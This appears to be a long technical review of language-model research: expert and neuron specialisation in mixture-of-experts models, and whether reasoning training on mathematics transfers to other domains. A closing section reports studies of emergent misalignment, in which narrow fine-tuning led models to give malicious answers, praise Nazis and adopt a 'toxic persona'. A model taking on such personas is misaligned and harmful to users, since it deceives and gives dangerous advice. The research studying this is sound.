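Zhou and colleagues kept the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer. Two samples from the same group shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, depending on the model, while samples from different groups shared 15% to 24%. The overlap expected by chance is about 6%.

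These percentages are the number of shared neurons divided by the size of one set, so they are higher than the Jaccard index, which is about 0.41 to 0.59 within groups and 0.08 to 0.13 between them. They are also not directly comparable with the overlaps in the map of 46 tasks. The overlap within a domain in that map was between different tasks, such as arithmetic and logic, but here it is between two samples from the same datasets.

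Format has a large effect too. Open-ended and multiple-choice texts on the same subject shared about 35% of their top neurons, compared with 61% to 67% for two samples in the same format and about 17% for different groups. All these figures are averages over four selection rates, from 1% to 12.5%. Changing the format therefore reduced the overlap by more than half as much as changing the group did. Some of this reduction is due to the data rather than the format, because the two versions come from different datasets and the multiple-choice version of mathematics includes science questions.

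The overlap of 0.87 between experts came entirely from multiple-choice questions, so the effect of format adds to the doubts about it. But a common format does not make the subjects look alike at the level of neurons. Among the multiple-choice groups alone, neuron overlap was 59% to 75% within a group and 17% to 25% between groups.

Two further checks suggest that the neurons differ for reasons other than routing and vocabulary. If each expert ranked its neurons in the same order for every domain, and only the number selected from each expert changed, different groups would share 29% to 49% of their top neurons. The actual overlap is well below this in every model. Zhou and colleagues also repeated the comparison using only the 6 to 11 tokens found in every sample. The overlap between groups rose, but 74% to 91% of the gap remained. The same common word evidently activates different neurons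 in a medical text and in a program.

The models depend on these neurons. When Zhou and colleagues switched off the top 10% of neurons for code, scores on two programming tests fell to at most 0.4% in all six models. Switching off a random 10% never lowered a test score by more than 16 points. Format mattered here as well. On a Chinese multiple-choice exam, Qwen3.5 scored 84.4% when intact, 76.8% without the neurons for open-ended Chinese text and 37.4% without those for Chinese multiple-choice questions. However, the researchers tested each removal only on matching tasks. A model without its code neurons might also fail at medicine, so the experiment doesn't show whether the neurons are specific to one domain.

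### How the findings fit together

A model can have specialised neurons without having an expert for medicine. For example, medical and legal texts might both use the same expert, expert 5, but each activate a hundred neurons in it, with no neurons in common.

The neurons are concentrated in certain experts, though. Zhou and colleagues looked at neurons that were in the top set for only one group of text. For each group, 13% to 23% of the experts together held 66% to 83% of these neurons. The router also chose these experts more often on text from the matching group. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they received 40% of the routing choices on that group's text and 14% on other text. In Qwen1.5, the difference was only about 4 percentage points.

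Most experts are therefore used in several domains, but more in some than in others. This is consistent with the lack of an obvious pattern in Mixtral and with the modest effects of changing routing weights, but it fits less well with the claim that models use nearly the same experts for every subject. Qwen3-30B-A3B is in both studies, and a difference of 26 points across whole texts is hard to reconcile with almost identical lists of experts. The most likely explanation is that routing is much more uniform at the end of a multiple-choice question than elsewhere.

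The specialised neurons develop early in training, without any instruction to separate subjects. In OLMoE, the top neurons already overlapped far more within groups than between them after 20 billion of about 5 trillion training tokens. This separation appears to be stable, even though the most important neurons change during training. Rankings of neuron importance at the beginning and end of pretraining had a correlation of only 0.34.

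### Training experts to separate by subject

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) concludes that we should not expect routing to match human categories unless training includes an explicit objective for it. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) tests such an objective in a model that uses 1 billion of its 14 billion weights for each token. In each layer, the router chooses from 127 experts, and one more expert is always active.

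The method relies on documents usually having one subject. During training, the router computes its weights for every token in the document and averages them. The experts with the highest averages form the document's pool, and the router then selects each token's experts from that pool alone. With a pool of 32, for example, a word in an article about proteins can use any 8 of those 32 experts. Similar documents tend to get similar pools, so groups of experts form around subjects even though nobody labels the documents.

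Ordinary load balancing would undermine this because it tends to spread each document's tokens across many experts. The researchers therefore balanced expert use over a much larger set of documents. They also varied the pool size at random, because a model trained with one fixed size worked poorly with others.

EMO was compared with a standard MoE model that had the same architecture and was trained on the same trillion tokens. When tokens were grouped by routing, the standard model's groups corresponded to categories such as prepositions and proper names, while EMO's corresponded to subjects such as health, US politics and film reviews. For most pairs of the 24 kinds of web page, similarity in expert use was above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO. The differences were clearest in later layers.

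### How well a subset works alone

In the main test, the researchers used a small set of examples to find the experts that EMO used most for each MMLU subject, then removed the others. With a quarter of the experts left, EMO's accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point, compared with more than 10 in the standard model. With an eighth left, it fell by about 3 points, compared with about 15.

They also tried adding the pool rule to a standard model that had already trained on a trillion tokens. The table gives both models' average MMLU accuracy after another 50 billion tokens of training.

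| Experts kept per layer | Pool rule throughout training | Pool rule only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8% | 42.3% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 41.3% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 38.8% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 35.4% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 32.1% |

Random guessing scores 25% on this test, so the full EMO model is only about 18 points above chance. Losing 3 points removes a sixth of that margin, and losing 15 leaves the standard model close to guessing.

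The averages leave out MMLU's "other" category, which mixes various subjects. In smaller versions trained on 130 billion tokens, subsets of EMO did worse on this category than small models trained from scratch, but matched or beat those models on the remaining subjects. The researchers regard this as evidence that abilities in EMO are local to groups of experts, since a mixed set of questions needs more than one group.

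The full model pays a small price for the separation.

| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Wang, Bhagia and Min describe the two models as equal in performance, but EMO scores 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on four of the five measures. Among the smaller versions, EMO scored lower on all five, so it probably does perform slightly worse.

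Results from the late version suggest that a standard model is not far from having separable experts. With about 5% more training, the model kept an accuracy of 38.8% using a quarter of its experts, whereas a standard model would have dropped to roughly 32%. Narrow load balancing is probably not the only obstacle to separation, because the standard model apparently used the broader kind as well and its experts still did not separate by subject. In these models, neurons specialise by subject under ordinary training, but whole experts specialise clearly only when training rewards it.

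Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest that developers could use this separation for safety, for example by switching off the experts for biomedical knowledge where there is a risk of misuse. Their tests don't yet support this, because they show only that the experts for a subject are nearly sufficient for it. Switching those experts off would block a dangerous ability only if they were also necessary. The model might still answer many biomedical questions using the remaining experts, along with the attention heads and the always-active expert, which it uses for every subject.

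EMO also separates documents by subject, not by the kind of reasoning they require. A company's accounts and a table of astronomical measurements can require the same addition, and Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same feature for both. If the two documents have different pools, EMO may have to learn that addition twice or leave it to the parts that all documents share. Its lower score on school mathematics is consistent with this duplication, but the researchers did not look for it.

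## Models trained to reason on mathematics alone

If a model uses some of the same parts to reason in several domains, training it on mathematics alone might also improve its science, programming or planning. This would help developers, because a program can check a mathematical answer, while a legal or medical answer is much harder to check. In this section, a domain is a subject or type of problem, such as mathematics, code or logic puzzles.

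### An audit of reasoning models

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested over 20 open models that do well at mathematics. They used four tests of mathematics, four of other reasoning (science, code, planning and medical exams) and four that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a passage.

For each test, they computed a model's relative gain over the model it was trained from, then averaged the gains within each group. The transferability index compares the averages:

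index = (average relative gain outside mathematics ÷ average relative gain in mathematics) × 100

If a model improves from 40 to 60 in mathematics, its relative gain is 0.5. If it also improves from 50 to 55 in science, its relative gain there is 0.1, and the index is 20. A negative index means that the model got worse outside mathematics.

Huan and colleagues report the index for nine models trained by SFT and six trained by RL. On the tests that need little reasoning, all nine SFT models have a negative index and five of the six RL models have a positive one. The contrast is weaker on tests of other reasoning, where eight of the nine SFT models also have a positive index and two of the RL models, at 10.0 and 15.8, do no better than typical SFT models.

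The two groups also started from different kinds of models. All six RL models began as base models, which have had only pretraining. Seven of the nine SFT models began as models that developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, so they had less room to improve on everyday tasks and more room to get worse.

### One base model trained in two ways

Huan and colleagues removed this difference in a controlled comparison. They trained one base model, Qwen3-14B, on 47,000 mathematics problems with either SFT or RL. The two SFT versions imitated correct solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B, one with long reasoning and the other with short solutions.

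For RL, the model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a program checked only whether the final result was right. The training algorithm, GRPO, then gave each answer an advantage:

advantage = (answer's score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73, which makes it more likely, and each wrong answer gets about −0.58, which makes it less likely. If all 16 are wrong, their scores are the same and the model learns nothing from the problem. This kind of RL can therefore only strengthen answers that the model already gives some of the time.

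| Test | Before training | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, short solutions | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
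| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting fabrications) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

RL improved all 12 scores and gave the best result on every test except ACPBench. SFT with long reasoning improved mathematics almost as much (an average of 49.8, compared with 53.8 for RL), but the model got worse at code, medical questions and all four everyday tasks.

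SFT also changed the model more than RL did. Huan and colleagues measured how far training had shifted the model's next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed. On IFEval prompts, which have nothing to do with mathematics, the shift was 0.283 for SFT with short solutions and 0.019 for RL. Both kinds of training took about 140 steps, but some of this difference may come from the learning rate, which scales the size of each adjustment and was 50 times higher for SFT.

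### The jump on the planning test

Scores on ACPBench, a planning benchmark, rose from 10.7 to at least 65 with every training method. Its questions are multiple-choice, and the original score is lower than guessing should give. A base model often fails to state its choice in a form that the marking program recognises, and training on mathematics gives it a lot of practice in ending with a clear answer. The model trained by SFT on short solutions had the highest ACPBench score but gained only 3 or 4 points on the AIME tests, so better mathematical reasoning can hardly explain its improvement in planning.

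This test accounts for about 87% of the RL model's average relative gain in other reasoning. The average score on the other three tests is 36.6 before training, 37.5 and 35.7 after the two SFT runs, and 46.2 after RL. Excluding this test, RL still has an advantage, but most of the apparent transfer from SFT disappears.

Removing ACPBench has an even larger effect on the transferability index. Calculated from the published scores, the index for other reasoning is about 84 for RL and 86 for SFT with long reasoning. The paper prints 79.6 and 68.6, which do not follow from those scores. Without ACPBench, the calculated values would be about 15 and zero. SFT with short solutions has an index of 741.5, because the index divides by the gain in mathematics and that model's gain was very small.

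Some of the losses look like format problems too. After SFT, the model scored 2.3% on telling factual text from fabricated text, far below what guessing would give. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar collapse in Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives about 10%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2% before training, 45.7% after RL on mathematics, and 1.1% after SFT on solutions by a stronger model, Qwen3-14B. The SFT model still solved 75% of the MATH500 problems, so it had probably stopped answering multiple-choice questions in the required format.

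### SFT on the model's own kind of answers

Hou and colleagues also argue that comparisons of SFT and RL have been unfair to SFT. In their RL run, the model wrote eight answers to each problem, while SFT usually uses one. When they gave SFT as many correct answers as RL had produced, about 39,000, its average on twelve general reasoning tests came close to RL's. When they added about 98,000 answers with wrong final results, to match the total number RL had produced, SFT's average matched RL's.

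With one answer per problem, SFT also transferred better when the answers came from the RL-trained version of the same model than when they came from the stronger Qwen3-14B. In the larger datasets, SFT beat RL when 90% of the answers came from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B. These results suggest that RL transfers well partly because the model learns from many answers close to its own. They don't show that RL is unnecessary, since most of the best training data came from the RL-trained model.

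Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to rare solution methods. They used another model to label the methods in each answer, found 138 methods in total, and showed that larger datasets contained more of the rare ones. It is less clear why the wrong answers help. They may contain useful steps, as Hou and colleagues suggest, or the model may be learning a general way of working that doesn't depend on reaching the right result.

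The length of training can also affect how well SFT appears to transfer. According to *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), performance in other domains first falls, then recovers and improves, so a short run can make transfer look worse than it is. Stronger models learned procedures such as backtracking, even from a toy arithmetic game, while weaker ones only copied the length of the solutions.

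*Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that the style of the solutions affects how well mathematical training transfers to other reasoning. Training Mistral-7B on short worked solutions raised its score on school mathematics from 40.7% to 72.4% but lowered its score on the logic test LogiQA from 37.0% to 34.9%. LIMO, a 32-billion-weight model trained on just 817 problems with long, self-checking solutions, improved its LogiQA score by about 12% of its starting value. In the audit by Huan and colleagues, LIMO has a positive index for other reasoning and a slightly negative one for everyday tasks.

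RL does not always protect a model's other abilities. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the mathematics data from the 2025 comparison. RL improved mathematics in both models, but many scores outside mathematics rose in one model and fell in the other. After SFT, Gemma got worse in every other domain, while Qwen improved on some tests of knowledge and planning and beat the RL models on GPQA-Diamond. The SFT solutions came from a larger Qwen model, so they probably suited Qwen better than Gemma. The 2025 result therefore depends partly on the choice of Qwen3-14B.

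### Domains that gain and domains that do not

Mathematics can also benefit from training in other domains. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) trained Qwen3-4B by RL on 5,000 problems from one of four domains and tested it on all four. The logic problems are about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie, and the puzzles come from 36 types of task. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

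| Training domain | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on knights-and-knaves problems improved performance on mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics barely helped with knights and knaves. If training only improved one skill that both domains share, the benefit should be less one-sided. Yang, Wang and colleagues suggest that Qwen saw a great deal of mathematics in pretraining, so RL on almost anything brings out its mathematical ability, whereas Qwen has to learn the logic problems and puzzles from scratch.

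The results in the science column require the same caution as those on ACPBench. The model scored 8% to 11% on GPQA before training on mathematics and only 19.6% after, still below the 25% expected from guessing. The whole gain could come from learning to answer in the right format.

The effect of mathematics training on science performance also depends on the order of training. Science training alone brought the model to 38.3% on GPQA. Training on mathematics first raised this to 40.8%, but training on the same mathematics problems after science lowered it to 25.4%, about the level of guessing.

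Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) had already found much the same asymmetry in larger models in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They built a collection of problems called Guru and trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights on 3,000 problems from each of six domains. The models improved at mathematics, code and science after training in other domains, but improved at logic, predicting what a program does, and reading tables mainly after training on data from those same domains. Training in other domains helped most on easy tests and hardly at all on the hardest ones.

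The researchers tried to limit the effect of format by training until accuracy stopped rising and by including the 32-billion-weight model, which follows instructions better from the start. The pattern was similar at both sizes, so format is unlikely to explain all of it, though it may explain some of the most striking gaps. On zebra puzzles, which require matching people to houses and pets from a list of clues, the 7-billion-weight Guru model scored 39.4% after training on all six domains, while two models trained on mathematics scored 1.0% and 0.6%. The test gives credit for partly correct solutions, so scores this low suggest that the two models often failed to produce a solution in the expected layout.

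Two studies conflict with these findings in different ways. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that mathematics is the best domain to train on and the hardest to improve by training on other domains. Training on mathematics improved results in every other domain tested, by up to 25.9 points, while training on database queries lowered results in mathematics by 4.0 points. These figures are mathematical bounds on performance, not test scores, and the domains differ from those in the other studies, so the conflict may be smaller than it looks.

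*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found little transfer from RL. Across 18 published models, accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points in the domains used for training and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. Hu and colleagues then trained a small model on 40,000 problems from one domain at a time. Training on mathematics improved performance on mathematics and code but lowered it on questions about law, finance and medicine. They conclude that gains carry over only between domains with similar patterns of reasoning. However, the model they trained on knowledge questions improved at mathematics and got worse at knowledge questions, which fits the asymmetry in Guru better than it fits their explanation.

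The starting model may account for much of the disagreement with Huan and colleagues. Hu and colleagues' main experiment used a model with 1.5 billion weights that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, so mathematics training had less ability left to bring out. It lowered that model's performance in other domains by 1.8 points, but raised performance by 1.4 points when they started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Format could also distort some of their results. One finance model in the audit fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, a medical test with the answers yes, no and maybe. Random guessing would score about 33%, so neither score can reflect medical knowledge.

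### A teacher's influence across domains

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model, and the choice of teacher can matter more than the domain of the questions. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, studied a form in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher rates every token:

rating = log(teacher's probability for the token) − log(student's probability for the token)

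If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.2, the rating is log 2, or about 0.69, and training makes the student more likely to produce that token.

When teacher and student came from the same base model, mathematics questions raised the student's coding score about as much as coding questions did, and both brought it near the teacher's level. Coding and science questions also improved the student's mathematics. When the teacher came from a different base model, coding questions improved coding clearly more than mathematics questions did. A stronger teacher from a different base model also produced a weaker student than a less able teacher from the student's own base model.

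A teacher can lower a student's performance in the same way. One teacher was good at mathematics but worse than the student at science, and training with it on either mathematics or science questions lowered the student's science score below its starting level. Problems that a teacher never solved were as useful for training as those it always solved, so the student was evidently not learning particular answers.

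A teacher from the same base model typically differs from the student only by a further round of RL. Li, Kong and colleagues' results suggest that this RL changes the model's answers in every domain, so questions from any domain are enough to pass the change on to the student. The results do not show that the change improves a shared reasoning skill, since a general habit, such as checking each step, could spread in the same way.

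### Skills that the base model already has

The asymmetry between mathematics and logic fits the idea of elicitation, in which training makes a model use an ability it already has. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025) tested this idea directly by trying to make base models reason like their trained versions without changing the base models' weights.

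The researchers first used a very small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they found a direction that pushes the base model towards that kind of step. The base model then wrote the solution while the trained model processed the same text. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the researchers identified the category from the trained model's activity and added the matching direction to the base model.

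For RL-trained models, adding the directions to the base model recovered an average of about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and trained versions, while changing only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter pair, accuracy on MATH500 was 61.1% for the base model, 81.8% with the added directions and 95.8% for the trained model. For models trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the method recovered only 11% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while SFT on another model's solutions teaches it new ones.

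The controls support the first part of this conclusion. Choosing the category at random reduced recovery to 20–28%, and replacing the directions with random ones made the base model worse than before. But the trained model still decided where to intervene and which direction to use, and that could be the hardest part of solving a problem. The low figure for SFT may only mean that the researchers failed to find good directions, as they acknowledge. They tested only mathematics, so the result explains why RL on mathematics improves mathematics but does not show that the same steps produce gains in code or science.

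Another way to test elicitation is to give the model many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.01, this is 1% for one attempt and almost 100% for 1,024. So a base model that fails once may still be able to solve the problem, and training that only makes correct answers more frequent should help much less when the model has many attempts.

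Cheng, Huang and colleagues mostly found this pattern, with RL usually raising accuracy on the first attempt but lowering the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. One exception was BoxNet, a planning task that Qwen rarely solved before training. RL on mathematics raised the share solved at the first attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. In the Guru study, training on all six domains also increased the number of zebra puzzles that models could solve given many attempts.

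Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain both gains and losses by treating a solution as the choice of a strategy followed by its execution. In their simplified model, RL keeps only the strategies that the training problems favour and preserves their relative probabilities from the base model. Suppose a base model tries strategies A, B and C on a new problem with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only C works. If mathematics training keeps B and C, the chance of choosing C rises from 0.2 to 0.2/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.4, but if it keeps A and B, the chance falls to zero. The same training can therefore help one domain and harm another without adding or removing any skill.

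Their inspection of actual solutions partly supports this. On 240 questions, with 16 answers to each, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers. Some of these strategies may be new, and the base model may use others less than once in 16 attempts.

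*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that is harder to explain as elicitation. A 7-billion-weight model received further SFT and RL on constraint puzzles alone, with a bonus for unusual correct solutions. The share of very hard competition mathematics problems it could solve rose from 16% to 36%, a large increase for training that contained no mathematics. This figure measures whether the model can solve a problem at all, rather than how reliably it does so. The model may have learned to combine reasoning steps in new ways, although the mathematical knowledge must have come from earlier training.

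### Changes in format and habits

A model can also carry over habits that have nothing to do with the new task. Huan and colleagues asked their models to write a resignation email, then looked for tokens that the base model would have ranked differently. They found 14 in the RL model's answer and 158 in the SFT model's, including many repetitions of "Wait" along with "Hmm" and "Alternatively". These words are useful when checking a proof but not when writing a resignation email. A similar habit seems to have helped LIMO. Training on long mathematical solutions made its answers longer in other domains, and its reasoning scores there improved.

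In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B by SFT to give counterexamples to false statements. The model picked up a harmful habit of trying to refute everything, so the share of true theorems that it recognised as true fell from 27% to zero. RL that rewarded only valid counterexamples raised the share to 65%, even though every statement in the RL training was also false. When the reward also gave partial credit, the share reached only 34%. What a model carries over from training can evidently depend on details of the reward as well as on the problems.

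However, format and habits do not explain all transfer. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes a model that improved on other tests after RL on logical proofs, but only when correct answers were rewarded. The average on those tests changed by −0.03 points when the reward depended only on the answer's format, and by −1.33 points when the reward was random. The experiment does not show whether training improved a skill or elicited one the model already had, since either could require rewards for correct answers.

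### Telling the explanations apart

Format is the easiest explanation to test. Researchers can report how many answers the marking program could read and compute accuracy on those answers alone, as *LogicSkills* did for its unfinished derivations. They can also give the base model a few solved examples that show the expected answer format. If the jump from 10.7 to 65 on ACPBench mostly disappears under these conditions, most of it was not a gain in planning.

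If training only elicits abilities the base model already has, the base model should solve the new problems in some of many attempts, and training in quite different domains should produce similar gains. If training instead improves a shared skill, the gains should depend on whether a problem uses that skill. For example, training on long additions should help with invoices and timetables that require difficult carrying, but not with those that require only looking up a number.

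On present evidence, elicitation best explains the gains in mathematics, at least for Qwen models. It explains why training on almost any domain improves mathematics, and why Venhoff and colleagues succeeded in steering base models. Format probably explains much of the change in multiple-choice scores, both gains and losses. The main evidence that training improves a shared skill is gains that persist over many attempts, as in BoxNet and the puzzle experiment, but there are still few such results.

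Circuit methods could provide a more direct test. Researchers could find the parts of a model that changed most during mathematics training and mattered for its new score, then restore their old activity while the model writes code. They could compare the drop in coding performance with the drop from restoring an equal number of other parts. If the gains in code and mathematics disappeared together, both would depend on the same change. Applying Venhoff and colleagues' directions to code would then help show what kind of change it was. If directions found on mathematics problems gave the base model most of the trained model's advantage in code, the base model must already have had the steps it needed for both.

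## Misbehaviour learned in one domain that appears in others

Fine-tuning can change a model's dispositions as well as its abilities. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to everyday questions. They called this emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that follows fine-tuning on bad examples from one narrow domain. In this section, a domain is the subject of the training examples or test questions, such as code, medicine or personal finance.

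### Insecure code and two controls

Betley and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer. Every answer contained a security weakness that the user had not asked for and was not told about. Betley and colleagues then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly. Some of its answers praised Nazis, recommended crimes or gave dangerous medical advice.

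Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude nonsense, at least 50 for coherence. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports misalignment rates of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The well-known 20% figure therefore comes from questions on which the effect was unusually strong.

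*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from the original experiment. In one, the answers contained secure code. In the other, they contained the same insecure code as before, but users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment on the standard questions, so insecure code alone is not enough to cause it. Betley and colleagues suggested that insecure code implies a malicious author when its weaknesses are hidden, but not when it is written for a class.

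The experiment shows that one tendency affects the model's answers on many subjects. It does not show how the model arrives at those answers, so it does not establish that the model uses a shared reasoning procedure.

### Changed behaviour with mostly intact abilities

Many other kinds of narrow data have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight domains, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, but the matching sets of correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

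Training on harmless data can also cause misbehaviour in other domains. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on false but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The more clearly the model had recognised the answers as false before training, the more misaligned it became. Of its answers to unrelated questions, 4% were misaligned after training on mildly wrong mathematics answers and over 60% after training on the most wrong ones.

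After this training, the model gave false answers in free-form responses but still assigned more probability to the true answers on multiple-choice questions. Its scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. It had evidently kept much of its knowledge but become less likely to answer honestly.

Misbehaviour can also increase without a large loss of general ability. In a larger comparison, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. In six of the models, the average score on tests of science, school mathematics and following instructions changed by less than 2 percentage points. One of the six, Llama-3.3-70B, had the second-largest increase in misbehaviour. If emergent misalignment depended on damage to general reasoning, its average score should have fallen further.

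### One direction in several models

Anna Soligo and colleagues offered evidence in 2025 that different kinds of narrow training cause the same internal change in a model. They computed a misalignment direction from the difference between a model's average activity on misaligned and aligned answers, much as others had computed the refusal direction. Models fine-tuned on different narrow datasets had very similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Intervening along one model's direction also suppressed misaligned behaviour in others.

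The similarity helps explain how training a model on bad financial advice can lead it to give bad medical advice. If both kinds of training move the model in the same direction, a change learned in one domain will affect answers in the other. But a direction that separates bad answers from good ones doesn't describe the steps that lead to either.

### Persona features

Wang and colleagues looked for features that could explain what the direction represents. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activity, then compared each feature's average activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning. They chose 1,000 features that had become more active and strengthened them one at a time in the original model. Ten of these had especially strong effects on misalignment.

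The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, is most active in pretraining text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. These results suggest an explanation in three steps:

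1. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people, including villains and people who give bad advice.
2. During fine-tuning, strengthening one of these personas makes the bad training answers more likely, so training strengthens it.
3. The persona influences answers on every subject, so the bad behaviour spreads beyond the training domain.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini showed a more direct sign of such a persona. After a version without safety training went through RL that rewarded insecure code, mentions of a "bad boy persona" sometimes appeared in its written reasoning. RL gives a model only a score for each answer, which conveys much less than a written example. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that training uses a representation of misbehaviour the model already has.

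The feature can also give early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while misalignment appeared on the test questions only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. In every model compared, the change in its activity correctly separated misaligned models from aligned ones.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. Fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or security advice led to misalignment rates of 17% to 35%. Strengthening one feature in a version of Gemma 3 27B that had not been trained on bad advice produced a misalignment rate of 62%. Randomly chosen features from the same pool almost never caused coherent misaligned answers.

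However, several related personas may contribute to the misbehaviour, in proportions that depend on the training data. Three features in Gemma 2 9B produced different kinds of misbehaviour in response to the same question, from declarations of world domination to rigid rules about gender. The features that were best at causing misalignment in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 did not remove it from fine-tuned models in every domain.

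Measuring persona directions in the training data predicts the spread of misbehaviour less reliably than measuring a feature in the trained model. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues made two datasets for each of 12 false facts, one from instructions to assert the fact and the other from descriptions of a world in which it was true. The first dataset caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, yet the two types scored similarly on all eight persona directions, including one for evil. The scores reflected the falsehood but did not predict how far the misbehaviour would spread.

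### A persona core present before fine-tuning

Features found by comparing a model before and after training might be effects of misalignment rather than its causes. In July 2026, Nadaf tested this by looking for a shared structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning.

The model processed the same answer twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, any difference in activity came from the description. For each of four domains, Nadaf kept the four directions, out of 5,120 dimensions, that best captured this difference. The sets overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale where 1 means that two sets span the same space and random sets would score 0.0008. Nadaf then combined them into a small common set of directions, or core, about 82% of which lay outside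 a similar core for writing style.

Nadaf then removed the core from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. In a separate experiment, Nadaf added the core to the activity of the original model, which had received no harmful fine-tuning.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the core removed from activity | 0.0% |
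| Fine-tuning with random directions removed from activity | 27.5% |
| Core added to the original model, strongest usable dose | 45.4% |

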